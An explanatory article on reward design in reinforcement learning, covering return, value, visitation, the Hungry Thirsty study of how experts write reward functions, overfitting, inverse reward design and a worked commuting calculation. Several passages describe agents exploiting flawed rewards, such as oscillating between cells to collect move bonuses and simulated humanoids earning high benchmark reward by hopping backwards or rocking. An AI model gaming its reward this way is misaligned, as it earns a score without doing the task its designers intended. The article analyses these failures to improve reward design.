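# Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning: Scoring States, Accumulated Return and Visitation

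## Reward, return, value and visitation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience how to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. The method has succeeded in Go, chess and poker, in cooling data centres and in fine-tuning language models. The reward function is the rule that produces the rewards. It is easy to write for chess, which already has winners and losers, but somebody has to invent one for driving a car. Practitioners call that work reward design. It gets little attention in teaching. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found only four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook on how to design a reward when the designer has no ready measure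 of performance.

Much of the difficulty in reward design arises because a reward function scores one step at a time, while the agent maximises the sum of those scores over a whole run. Which behaviour earns the highest total therefore depends on how often the agent visits each state. A grid of six cells is enough to show this exactly.

### The grid and its rewards

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
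| D | E | goal |

The agent starts in cell A and has to reach the goal, which ends the run. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is only the agent's cell. The actions are moves up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. A transition is one step, made up of a state, an action and the next state, such as (A, right, B). On this grid each move has only one possible result, but in general the environment has a probability for each possible next state. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states, reward function and discount factor (a number explained below) together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

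A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. The examples use two policies. The direct policy moves right in A, B, D and E, and down in C. The wavering policy differs only in B, where it moves right to C or left to A with equal probability. A trajectory, written τ, is one complete run. Under the direct policy it is always A, right, B, right, C, down, goal.

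Some authors write the reward as R(s), which depends on the state alone. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses R(s, a), which depends on the state and the action, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues use R(s, a, s′), which depends on the whole transition. If the reward in the example is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, all three give the same value: R(B) = R(B, right) = R(B, right, C) = −1.

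The choice of form matters when the reward must depend on more than the current state. An extra penalty for bumping into the wall must depend on at least the action, since standing in A is harmless and moving up from A is the mistake. A bonus of 10 for arriving at the goal depends on the whole transition. If the floor were slippery and the move down from C failed one time in ten, R(C, down) could give only the average bonus, 9. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) notes that in very random environments the transition form can also make a reward function easier to learn from data.

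### From reward to return

The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

G(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where T is the number of steps. The direct route has a return of −3. A run that steps back once, A, B, A, B, C, goal, takes five steps and has a return of −5.

Many tasks have no natural end, and there a plain sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward for every step of delay:

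G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 for the direct route and about −4.10 for the run with one step back. The figures below are undiscounted unless a value of γ is given.

Because policies and environments can involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return, J(π), which is the mean of G(τ) over the trajectories that the policy produces. For the direct policy, J is −3. The wavering policy turns back once on average, which adds two steps, so its J is −5.

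This reward function gives −1 for each step, so the return is minus the time taken, and the expected return is minus the mean time. Maximising the expected return therefore means minimising the mean time to the goal, which fully describes the task in ordinary words. Knox uses a grid with the same rule in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, and advises designers to aim for returns that people can interpret this way. His other example is a board game without draws, where the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The return then shows whether the agent won, and the expected return is the probability of winning.

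Other fields also emphasize the total over individual steps. In the list of equivalent terms compiled by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, utility theory has a term for the return (utility) and evolutionary algorithms have a rough equivalent (fitness), but neither has a term for the reward of a single step. In their own work, they mostly analyze whole trajectories because they judged the consequences of a trajectory score easier to work out than those of a reward function.

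### Value, advantage and visitation

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy:

V(s) = mean of G(τ) over trajectories that start in s and follow π.

The value of a state is a forecast of return that depends on the policy, whereas the state's reward is a fixed part of the task. The table lists both for each cell, along with the mean number of steps the agent spends there on a run from A.

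| Cell | Reward | Value, direct policy | Value, wavering policy | Visits, direct policy | Visits, wavering policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

All five cells have the same reward, but their values differ because value includes future rewards. The value of a state is the next reward plus the mean value of the state that follows, discounted if γ is below 1. Under the wavering policy, this recursion gives V(B) = −1 + ½(−1) + ½(−5) = −4.

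An action has a value too. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The advantage of an action is the difference

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

that is, how much better the action is than what the policy would do there on average. Take cell B under the wavering policy. Going right has Q = −2 and an advantage of +2; going left has Q = −6 and an advantage of −2. The positive number marks a place where the policy could improve. The direct policy is already optimal, so no action has a positive advantage under it. In B, going right scores 0, bumping into the top wall −1 and going back to A −2.

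People confuse value and advantage with reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that reward functions learned from human feedback can encode how to reach a goal, which is information that belongs to value and advantage, instead of the goal itself.

Visitation, or the occupancy measure, records how often a policy is in each state:

d(s) = P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …,

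where P(s₂ = s) is the probability that the agent is in s after two steps. Without discounting, d(s) is the mean number of visits in the table. With γ = 0.9 the direct policy has visitations of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for A, B and C. For a task that never ends one can use long-run shares of time instead. If every arrival at the goal put the agent straight back in A, the wavering policy would spend 40% of its steps in A, 40% in B and 20% in C.

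When rewards depend only on the state, visitation gives a second way to calculate the expected return:

J(π) = sum over all states of d(s) × R(s).

For the wavering policy this is 2(−1) + 2(−1) + 1(−1) = −5, as before. Each state's reward is multiplied by the number of visits to that state, so its contribution to the total depends on both.

### When a reward function is aligned

A reward function and its discount factor rank trajectories by return. People also have preferences about how a task should go. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) calls a reward function human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to gambles, which are probability distributions over trajectories and which the reward function ranks by expected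 return. These comparisons only make sense between runs with the same starting conditions. For example, a one-step walk from C is not better behaviour than a three-step walk from A just because its return is higher.

A reward function can rank every certain outcome correctly and still rank gambles over those outcomes incorrectly. Knox gives the example of a car with three possible trajectories: a successful drive with a return of 10, staying parked with a return of 0, and a crash with a return of −50. Nobody would dispute that order. But a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked, and Knox marks the case as a mismatch with the human ordering.

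This gamble has a lower expected return than staying parked only if the return of a crash is below −90. To match the preferences of people who would refuse even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, it would have to be below −9,990. Neither figure can be inferred from the order of the three certain outcomes.

The grid with a reward of −1 per step needs the same check. A certain walk of five steps and an even chance of three or seven steps both have an expected return of −5. Treating them as equal is right if the people concerned care about mean time. Somebody with a deadline after six steps would prefer the certain walk, so for that person the reward function is misaligned, even though it is easy to read.

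The definition requires more than a correct optimal policy. One of Knox's variants of the grid gives a reward of 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move, so that the return counts mistakes. Its optimal policies are the same shortest routes. Yet a run that bumps into the wall once (four steps) and a run that steps back once (five steps) both have a return of −1, although the four-step run is better if the aim is to arrive quickly. Muslimani and colleagues argue that such differences matter when an agent learns while deployed, because it then spends much of its time following policies that are not optimal. The variant's rewards also become wrong if somebody moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which moves lead there, whereas a reward of −1 per step until the goal still describes the task.

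All this assumes that the people concerned agree on a ranking and that some reward function can reproduce it. For a self-driving car, these people include passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues expect the weight of each to vary with the vehicle and the region. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that, under its four background assumptions, a reward function can reproduce the ranking only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Even a perfectly aligned reward function does not guarantee that the trained agent will behave well, because the algorithm may fail to find a good policy.

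### A verdict on a state or a term in a sum

The word "reward" suggests a judgement, and definitions in the literature encourage that reading. Wulfe and colleagues say the reward "measures the quality of a transition". Murphy says the agent uses the reward function "to measure the value of performing an action in a given state", in the same sentence that introduces the value function. Both works then correctly define the objective as an expected sum, but a designer who remembers only the description will grade each state on how good it is.

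The learning algorithm receives only the grades, not the reasons for them, and adds them up. Another of Knox's variants gives +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. This grades individual moves correctly, since every good move scores higher than every bad one. But the total counts the moves made towards the goal, and the agent can make more of those by retreating before it reaches the goal. The direct route scores 3. The run that steps back from B to A scores 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and further retreats raise the total further.

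Reading reward as a verdict does no harm in some tasks. If a run lasts a single step, or if actions don't affect later states, then taking the best reward at each step gives the best total, and the designer only has to grade. Reinforcement learning is mostly used for tasks that last more than one step and in which actions affect later states.

### Short-sighted designers and short-sighted agents

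"Myopic" can describe either a reward designer or an agent. Knox applies it to designers who set rewards to rank states by desirability, without considering the sum of those rewards. In a study he reports, 83% of experts used this "myopic" design strategy. Textbooks apply the word to agents whose discount factor is at or near zero, so that later rewards hardly count towards the sum they maximise.

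The faults look quite different on the grid. If an agent with γ = 0 is given the sound rule of −1 per step, every move in every cell is worth −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one move over another. With γ = 0.1, the direct route is worth −1.11 and wandering forever is worth about −1.111. The right policy is better by only about 0.001, which a learning algorithm could easily miss. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth −2.71 and wandering forever is worth −10.

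Under the short-sighted designer's +1 rule, the agent with γ = 0 takes whichever move earns a reward immediately. That is always a move towards the goal, so it arrives in three steps. The agent's short-sightedness cancels out the flaw in the reward rule. Raising γ to 0.9, as one would to correct short-sightedness, makes the behaviour worse, because from C the agent can collect 1 by finishing or about 4.7 by stepping back and forth between C and B forever.

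## How reinforcement learning experts write reward functions

The figure of 83% comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), in which Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small grid and to talk while they did it. In the paper's survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They wrote one, trained an agent on it, watched the result, changed the numbers and trained again. Knox and colleagues had heard the same from researchers on self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had set up a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the trained policy was satisfactory.

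Designers tinker with reward functions because the true measure of success is often sparse. A reward given only for the outcome provides a learning algorithm with little to go on at first, so designers add dense rewards along the way. The same few numbers must then both define the task and speed up learning. Booth and colleagues asked how tuning these numbers for speed affects the definition of the task.

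### The Hungry Thirsty grid

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a modified version of a grid task that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. A run lasts 200 steps. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between cells. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. At each step it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

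The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Thirst matters only because it prevents eating. The best policy is to eat until thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so the designer sets four numbers and cannot reward the agent for being in a particular cell. The table shows the task metric, written as a reward function, and the values that two participants, P25 and P23, chose.

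| Agent's condition | Task metric | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task-metric column is a good reward function because its sum is the number of steps the agent spends fed. This reward is sparse, but Booth and colleagues report that any of the algorithms they offered participants could learn from it. A participant could therefore have solved the reward design problem by copying the metric.

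### What the participants submitted

The participants came from four research universities in the United States. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, 5 were research master's students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. To count as an expert, a person had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Nearly all of these experts were students, so the results may not hold for engineers with years of practice.

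Each session took an hour. Participants worked in a programming notebook, where they chose the four rewards, a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor. They had to train at least three agents, and the food and water moved to new corners each time. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination. Everyone received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten on the task metric received another $10. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

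The researchers judged the submissions using value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from the rules of the environment, so luck in training did not affect the comparison. For each placement of food and water, they computed one policy from the task metric and another from the participant's rewards and discount factor. They ran each policy 100 times with the same random seed. If the participant's policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the task metric's policy did, they counted the reward function as valid for that layout.

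| Grid | Participants | Valid, adjacent corners | Valid, opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

At least 11 people, including P23, wrote a reward function that works when food and water are close together and fails when they are far apart. With P23's reward function, an agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty earns 0.5 on most steps. Eating raises that to 1, but the agent has to reach the food before it becomes thirsty. On the smaller grid the food can be as little as 3 steps away, and the chance of getting there in time is 0.9³, about 73%. From the opposite corner the walk is 9 steps and the chance falls to 0.9⁹, about 39%. An agent that becomes thirsty on the way earns −0.05 for nearly every step back. The longer trip isn't worth the risk, so the optimal policy is to stay near the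 water and remain hungry.

The finding that 53% of experts wrote an invalid reward function depends on testing every function on the hardest layout. This is fair in one respect, since the task was to write rewards that work wherever the food and water are. But a participant who drew easy layouts would have seen little sign of a problem, and the bonus depended on how well the agent trained rather than on this test. The test also used each participant's own discount factor, so some failures may come from that choice as much as from the four rewards.

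Hungry Thirsty is only one task, and it is unusual in having an exact metric that everybody knows. In other respects it is easier than most tasks, because the designer sets only four numbers and doesn't have to deal with sensors. There are far fewer ways to go wrong than in real tasks.

### What they said while writing

The researchers labelled every statement in the transcripts and sorted 990 labels into 212 narrow themes and then 10 broad ones. In one narrow theme, 83% of participants weighed how good each state is. P25 began, "It's best to be ¬H∧¬T, so I'll set that to the max, 1." (H stands for hungry, T for thirsty and ¬ for "not".) P25 then worked down to the worst state, hungry and thirsty, and gave it −1. Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy for these rewards is to keep drinking indefinitely.

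Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might visit some states more than others. One of them, P23, warned that "a positive reward for H ∧ ¬T is not the way to go" because the agent would rather collect rewards at the water than look for food. Yet the reward function discussed above gives that state +0.5, so knowing the principle evidently did not guarantee that a participant would apply it.

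Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and all but two tried more than one. About half named a specific fault before making a change. P5 realised that "I'm penalizing the H ∧ T state too much", because the agent would incur the penalty again on its way back to the water. P5 was thinking about visitation, though only to adjust a reward already chosen. Others guessed, such as P28, who ranked the states from worst to best and gave one of them an arbitrary small value.

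Of the 30 participants, 29 (97%) added shaping, although none was needed, which helps explain how grading went wrong. In this grid, grading states strictly by the task metric, with 1 for fed and 0 for hungry, would produce a valid reward function. P25 instead judged being free of thirst to be better than being fed, probably because an agent has to drink before it can eat. Drinking is useful because of what it leads to, but P25 rewarded it as if it were part of the goal.

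Booth and colleagues conclude that neglect of accumulation was the main cause of invalid reward functions. The transcripts make this plausible, and some, such as P25's, let readers trace the reasoning from the remark to the number to the behaviour. The counts alone are weaker evidence. Twenty-five participants weighed the goodness of states and 14 wrote valid functions, so at least 9 did both. Only five did not weigh states, which is too few for a useful comparison. To establish the cause, researchers would have to assign some designers to grade states and others to work out returns, then compare the results.

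Knox and Stone found the same habit in a 2015 study of non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback. No team appears to have repeated the think-aloud study. In the closest follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between reward functions drawn mainly from that study's data, rather than write their own.

### Tuning a reward function to one learner

Trial and error carries a second risk, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on the data used to build it and badly on new data. A designer who keeps adjusting rewards until one particular algorithm does well may end up with numbers that suit only that algorithm. Let M(r, D) be the average score on the task metric when agents learn from reward function r in a set of learning conditions D, where the conditions include the algorithm, its settings and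 the environment. Then r₁ is overfit to a narrow set of conditions D₁ if some other reward function r₂ exists such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

for the wider range of conditions D.

To see how often this could happen, the researchers gave each of the four rewards one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped combinations that clearly reward the agent for staying at the water and tested the remaining 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action, and added up the fed steps across 2,000 training runs. They then changed one setting, trained again, and checked whether the reward functions ranked in the same order.

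Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A tau of 0.07 means that, leaving ties aside, the two rankings order about 53.5% of pairs the same way, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Because these take much longer to train, the researchers based this comparison on 107 participant-written reward functions that were valid in easy layouts.

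| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

In some extreme cases, the same reward function gave very different results when the discount factor γ or the learning algorithm changed. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. Out of 400,000 steps, the agent was fed for between 5,000 and 20,000 when γ was 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 when γ was 0.8. One participant's reward function led to about 232,000 fed steps with DDQN and roughly a hundred with A2C.

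A low tau in the discount-factor rows mixes two effects, because changing γ can change which policy is optimal, as it did on the six-cell grid, as well as how easily the agent learns. The learning rate only controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, not which policy is optimal, so its tau of 0.11 is clearer evidence. Chance probably lowers all the tau values somewhat, because many of the 5,196 reward functions may perform about equally badly, and ten agents each are too few to rank those reliably. Still, the researchers retrained the most extreme cases up to 1,000 times, and the differences held.

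The participants' own reward functions showed a similar pattern. For the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, the researchers trained new agents with every reward function each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. In 15 cases (68%), an earlier attempt beat the final choice by at least 20,000 fed steps with at least one of the algorithms. P20 abandoned a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that used rewards as large as 100 and scored 1,031.

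This test is looser than the definition. It shows that a participant discarded a reward function that would have worked better with another algorithm, but not that the final choice was better with the algorithm the participant used. The threshold is also only 2% of the million training steps, and each participant's final choice was compared with several alternatives under three algorithms. The 68% figure is therefore better evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary practice than of how common it is.

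Overfitting matters most when researchers compare algorithms. If a team tunes the reward function and then removes a component from its algorithm, performance may drop only because the reward function no longer suits the algorithm. Readers often cannot check this because papers omit the details. Knox and colleagues found that only one of ten driving papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found that the best algorithm settings and the best reward function often depend on each other, and they propose searching for both together. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and stays fixed, and another that helps the algorithm learn and can be adjusted like any other setting.

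Language models now do some of this tinkering. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions as code, agents train on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. In one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the model wrote eight reward functions that all passed the initial checks, but the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Of the 30 ways the researchers tried to improve these methods, only four clearly helped across tasks. Later rounds helped less and less, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights in a sum, as the driving researchers had done by hand.

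Automation also does not ensure that a high score means good behaviour. Nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two members of the team who watched videos of them found all nine unnatural. Two raters is a very small panel, but the researchers also programmed one humanoid to hop backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned comparable rewards. The fault in those cases lay in the benchmark's reward function, so better search would not have removed it.

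### Reading a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) attributes wrong behaviour partly to the agent taking the written reward function literally, and not only to the designer mistakes discussed so far. It treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

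*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that must reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects only grass and dirt, and writes rewards that favour short routes and discourage walking on grass. When the robot is put to use, it encounters lava. Alice's rewards don't penalise lava, so a robot that follows them literally walks straight through it. But there was no lava where Alice tested her rewards, and any reward she assigned to it would have produced the same behaviour there, so the missing penalty gives no information about whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

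The formal version needs an assumption about how people choose rewards. Call the written reward function w̃, the intended one w*, and the environment Alice had in mind M̃. The assumption is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × U),

where U is the expected return, measured by the intended rewards w*, of an agent that follows the written rewards w̃ in M̃. In words, designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are thinking of. The number β says how reliably they do so. With β at 0 the written rewards reveal nothing, and a large β describes a designer who almost always gets M̃ right. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards,

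P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*),

and ends up with a probability for each reward function that Alice might have intended. An exact calculation is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward function she could have written. One approximation has the agent work out how it would behave in M̃ under the written rewards, and then treat that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it.

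To act on these probabilities, the agent in the experiments drew a sample of possible reward functions and chose the route whose worst return across the sample was highest. On simulated test maps that were 5% lava, agents that planned this way entered the lava less often than literal agents. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges a drawback of this caution, which is that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

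Booth and colleagues see their findings as supporting this approach, and the layout results fit it well. In the easy layouts, P23's reward values and the task metric lead to equally good behaviour. An agent that knew P23 had those layouts in mind would treat either one as what P23 might have intended, so in the hard layout it would have reason to doubt that P23 wanted it to stay at the water.

This support is limited, because five of the 30 reward functions failed even with food and water in adjacent corners. An agent that trusted its designer's judgement about the easy case would draw the wrong conclusion from those five. The participants also knew that the layout would vary, so an agent could not assume that they had only easy layouts in mind.

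*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested a method in which people write a separate reward function for each training environment. The method then combines these functions, treating each as evidence about a common intention. Across a grid task and a robot-arm task, this took people 51.4% less time on average than the usual approach of finding one reward function that works in all the environments. The results also had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered.

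For the grid part of that study, the researchers recruited 30 people online, showed them the path the agent should take, and asked them to adjust sliders to produce it. These participants chose rewards by their effect on behaviour, as inverse reward design assumes. But most of the experts in Hungry Thirsty chose rewards, at least some of the time, by how good a state seemed.

In two later proposals, the designer provides more information. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program proposes new environments where the designer's answer would help determine the intended rewards. For P23, a layout with food and water in opposite corners would be a good choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from the written reward function and learns a correction to it from people's preferences between trajectories. Either method could reveal a mistake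 that isn't visible in the written numbers, because the designer has to respond to something beyond the original list of states.

Inferring a designer's intent from the reward numbers alone is harder if designers share a bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model in which errors are unsystematic, and left biased errors and studies of real designers to future work. Participants such as P25 erred systematically by rewarding means as if they were goals. Booth and colleagues propose extending inverse reward design to allow for such patterns. An agent would then need a model of how people turn a ranking of states into numbers, as well as the existing model of how those numbers lead to behaviour.

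## Why a ranking of states does not fix behaviour

If an agent could stay in whichever state it liked, a ranking of states would settle its behaviour, because it would go to the best state and remain there whatever the exact rewards. It can't do this in Hungry Thirsty, where an agent that eats gets thirsty after ten steps on average and then has to spend time in worse states before it can eat again. The agent therefore has to choose between different combinations of steps spent fed, thirsty and walking. Which combination earns the most depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

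### Return as visits times rewards

The formula that multiplies each state's reward by its visitation follows from the definition of expected return. Start with

J(π) = mean of [R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …].

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each step can be treated separately. At step t the agent is in state s with probability P(s_t = s), which gives

mean of R(s_t) = sum over all states of P(s_t = s) × R(s).

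Putting this back produces a sum over steps and states. Grouping the terms by state instead of by step gives

J(π) = sum over all states of R(s) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …].

The bracketed term is the visitation d(s), so J(π) is the sum of d(s) × R(s). We can regroup the infinite sum this way because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) gives the same proof for rewards that also depend on the action.

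In this formula, the policy affects only the visits, and the designer sets only R. The agent therefore compares the total reward of every pattern of visits it could produce, and the designer may never have considered those patterns.

### Which visitations are possible

An agent cannot visit states in arbitrary proportions, because after the start it can enter a state only from one that leads to it. On the six-cell grid, the wavering policy visits A twice on average, once at the start and once coming back from B. It visits B twice, each time from A, and C once, from B. No policy could visit C without first visiting B or E, the only cells that lead to it.

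Written for every state, this bookkeeping gives the flow constraints. Let d(s, a) be the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Then for each state s,

sum over a of d(s, a) = P(s₀ = s) + γ × sum over s′ and a′ of d(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′),

where P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The left side counts visits to s. The right side counts starts in s plus discounted arrivals. No visit count can be negative, either.

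The visits d(s, a) of every policy satisfy these constraints, and any set of numbers that satisfies them gives the visits of some policy. Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing a feasible set of visits. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is d(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. For example, the wavering policy goes left from B once and right once, so each action has probability one half there.

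The constraints are all linear. Each equation restricts the visit counts to a flat slice of the space of possible counts, and each requirement that a count be at least zero cuts off one side of that space. With γ below 1, the counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so none can grow without limit. The feasible set is therefore a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in far more than three dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the set of all mixtures of the visit counts of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners are exactly the visit counts of deterministic policies. Policies that differ only in states they never reach share a corner.

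Some corner of the polytope always achieves the best return. Every other point is a mixture of corners, and because return is linear in visits, the point's return is the same weighted average of the corners' returns. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of those corners does at least as well. If two corners tie, every mixture of the two has the same return.

Economists and operations researchers formulated sequential decisions in terms of visitation long before modern reinforcement learning. *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (Manne, 1960) solved an inventory control problem by linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the working-paper version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959), the unknowns are the joint probabilities of being in state i and taking decision j. These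 probabilities measure visitation as the long-run share of time spent on each state-decision pair. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note in the same journal issue as the 1960 paper, used the properties of linear programs to prove that an optimal solution without randomisation exists.

The corners matter for reward design because a gradual change in reward can change behaviour abruptly. The optimal policy stays at one corner until another gives a higher return, then jumps to that one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* plots such a jump for a three-state example. In Hungry Thirsty, an agent with a slightly excessive reward for being hungry but not thirsty either commutes properly or gives up eating, rather than eating slightly less than it should.

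### The commuting calculation

A simplified model shows where that jump happens. It is an illustration worked out by hand, and none of the arithmetic comes from Booth and colleagues. Suppose the agent has two strategies:

- It can commute. It eats for 10 steps at a reward of 1, gets thirsty, walks d steps to the water at reward a per step, drinks, and walks d steps back at reward b.
- It can stay at the water, not thirsty but hungry, and collect b on every step.

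Here a is the reward for being hungry and thirsty, b is the reward for being hungry and not thirsty, and d is now a distance, not a visitation. One round of commuting takes 10 + 2d steps and earns 10 + da + db. Staying put for the same number of steps earns (10 + 2d)b. Subtracting one from the other, commuting wins when

10(1 − b) > d(b − a).

The left side is what the agent gains by being fed instead of waiting at the water, and the right side is what it loses by walking while thirsty. The walk back cancels out, because an agent that isn't thirsty earns b whether it is walking or waiting.

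P25 sets a = −1 and b = 0.3, so commuting yields more reward when 7 > 1.3d, which holds up to a distance of about 5.4 steps. P23 sets a = −0.05 and b = 0.5, so the condition is 5 > 0.55d, which holds up to about 9.1 steps. With the task metric as the reward, a and b are both 0, so the condition is 10 > 0, which holds at any distance.

The totals for one round show how the same visits can lead to opposite decisions:

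| Reward function | Distance | Commuting earns | Staying earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25 | 3 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| P25 | 9 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| P23 | 3 | 11.35 | 8 |
| P23 | 9 | 14.05 | 14 |
| Task metric | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Task metric | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The simple model predicts that P23's reward function just works for the 9-step walk between opposite corners of the 4 × 4 grid, by a margin of 0.05 over 28 steps. Booth and colleagues found that it fails there, so the model must leave out something that matters.

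### Adding the aborted trips

The most important omission is that the agent may get thirsty on the way to the food and have to turn back at reward a. A trip of d steps succeeds with probability q = 0.9^d, so the agent needs 1/q attempts on average.

To include these trips, replace d on the right side of the condition with the mean number of thirsty steps per meal. An attempt adds 10(1 − q) − dq thirsty steps on average, counting successful attempts as zero. Multiplying by 1/q attempts and adding the d steps back to the water after the meal gives

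thirsty steps per meal = 10(1/q − 1).

This is 3.7 for a distance of 3, not much more than the simple model's 3. For a distance of 9 it is 15.8. The condition for commuting simplifies to

0.9^d > (b − a)/(1 − a).

P23's limit falls from 9.1 steps to 6.1 and now agrees with the published results for both adjacent and opposite corners. P25's limit falls from 5.4 to 4.1. The task metric still works at every distance because its right side is zero.

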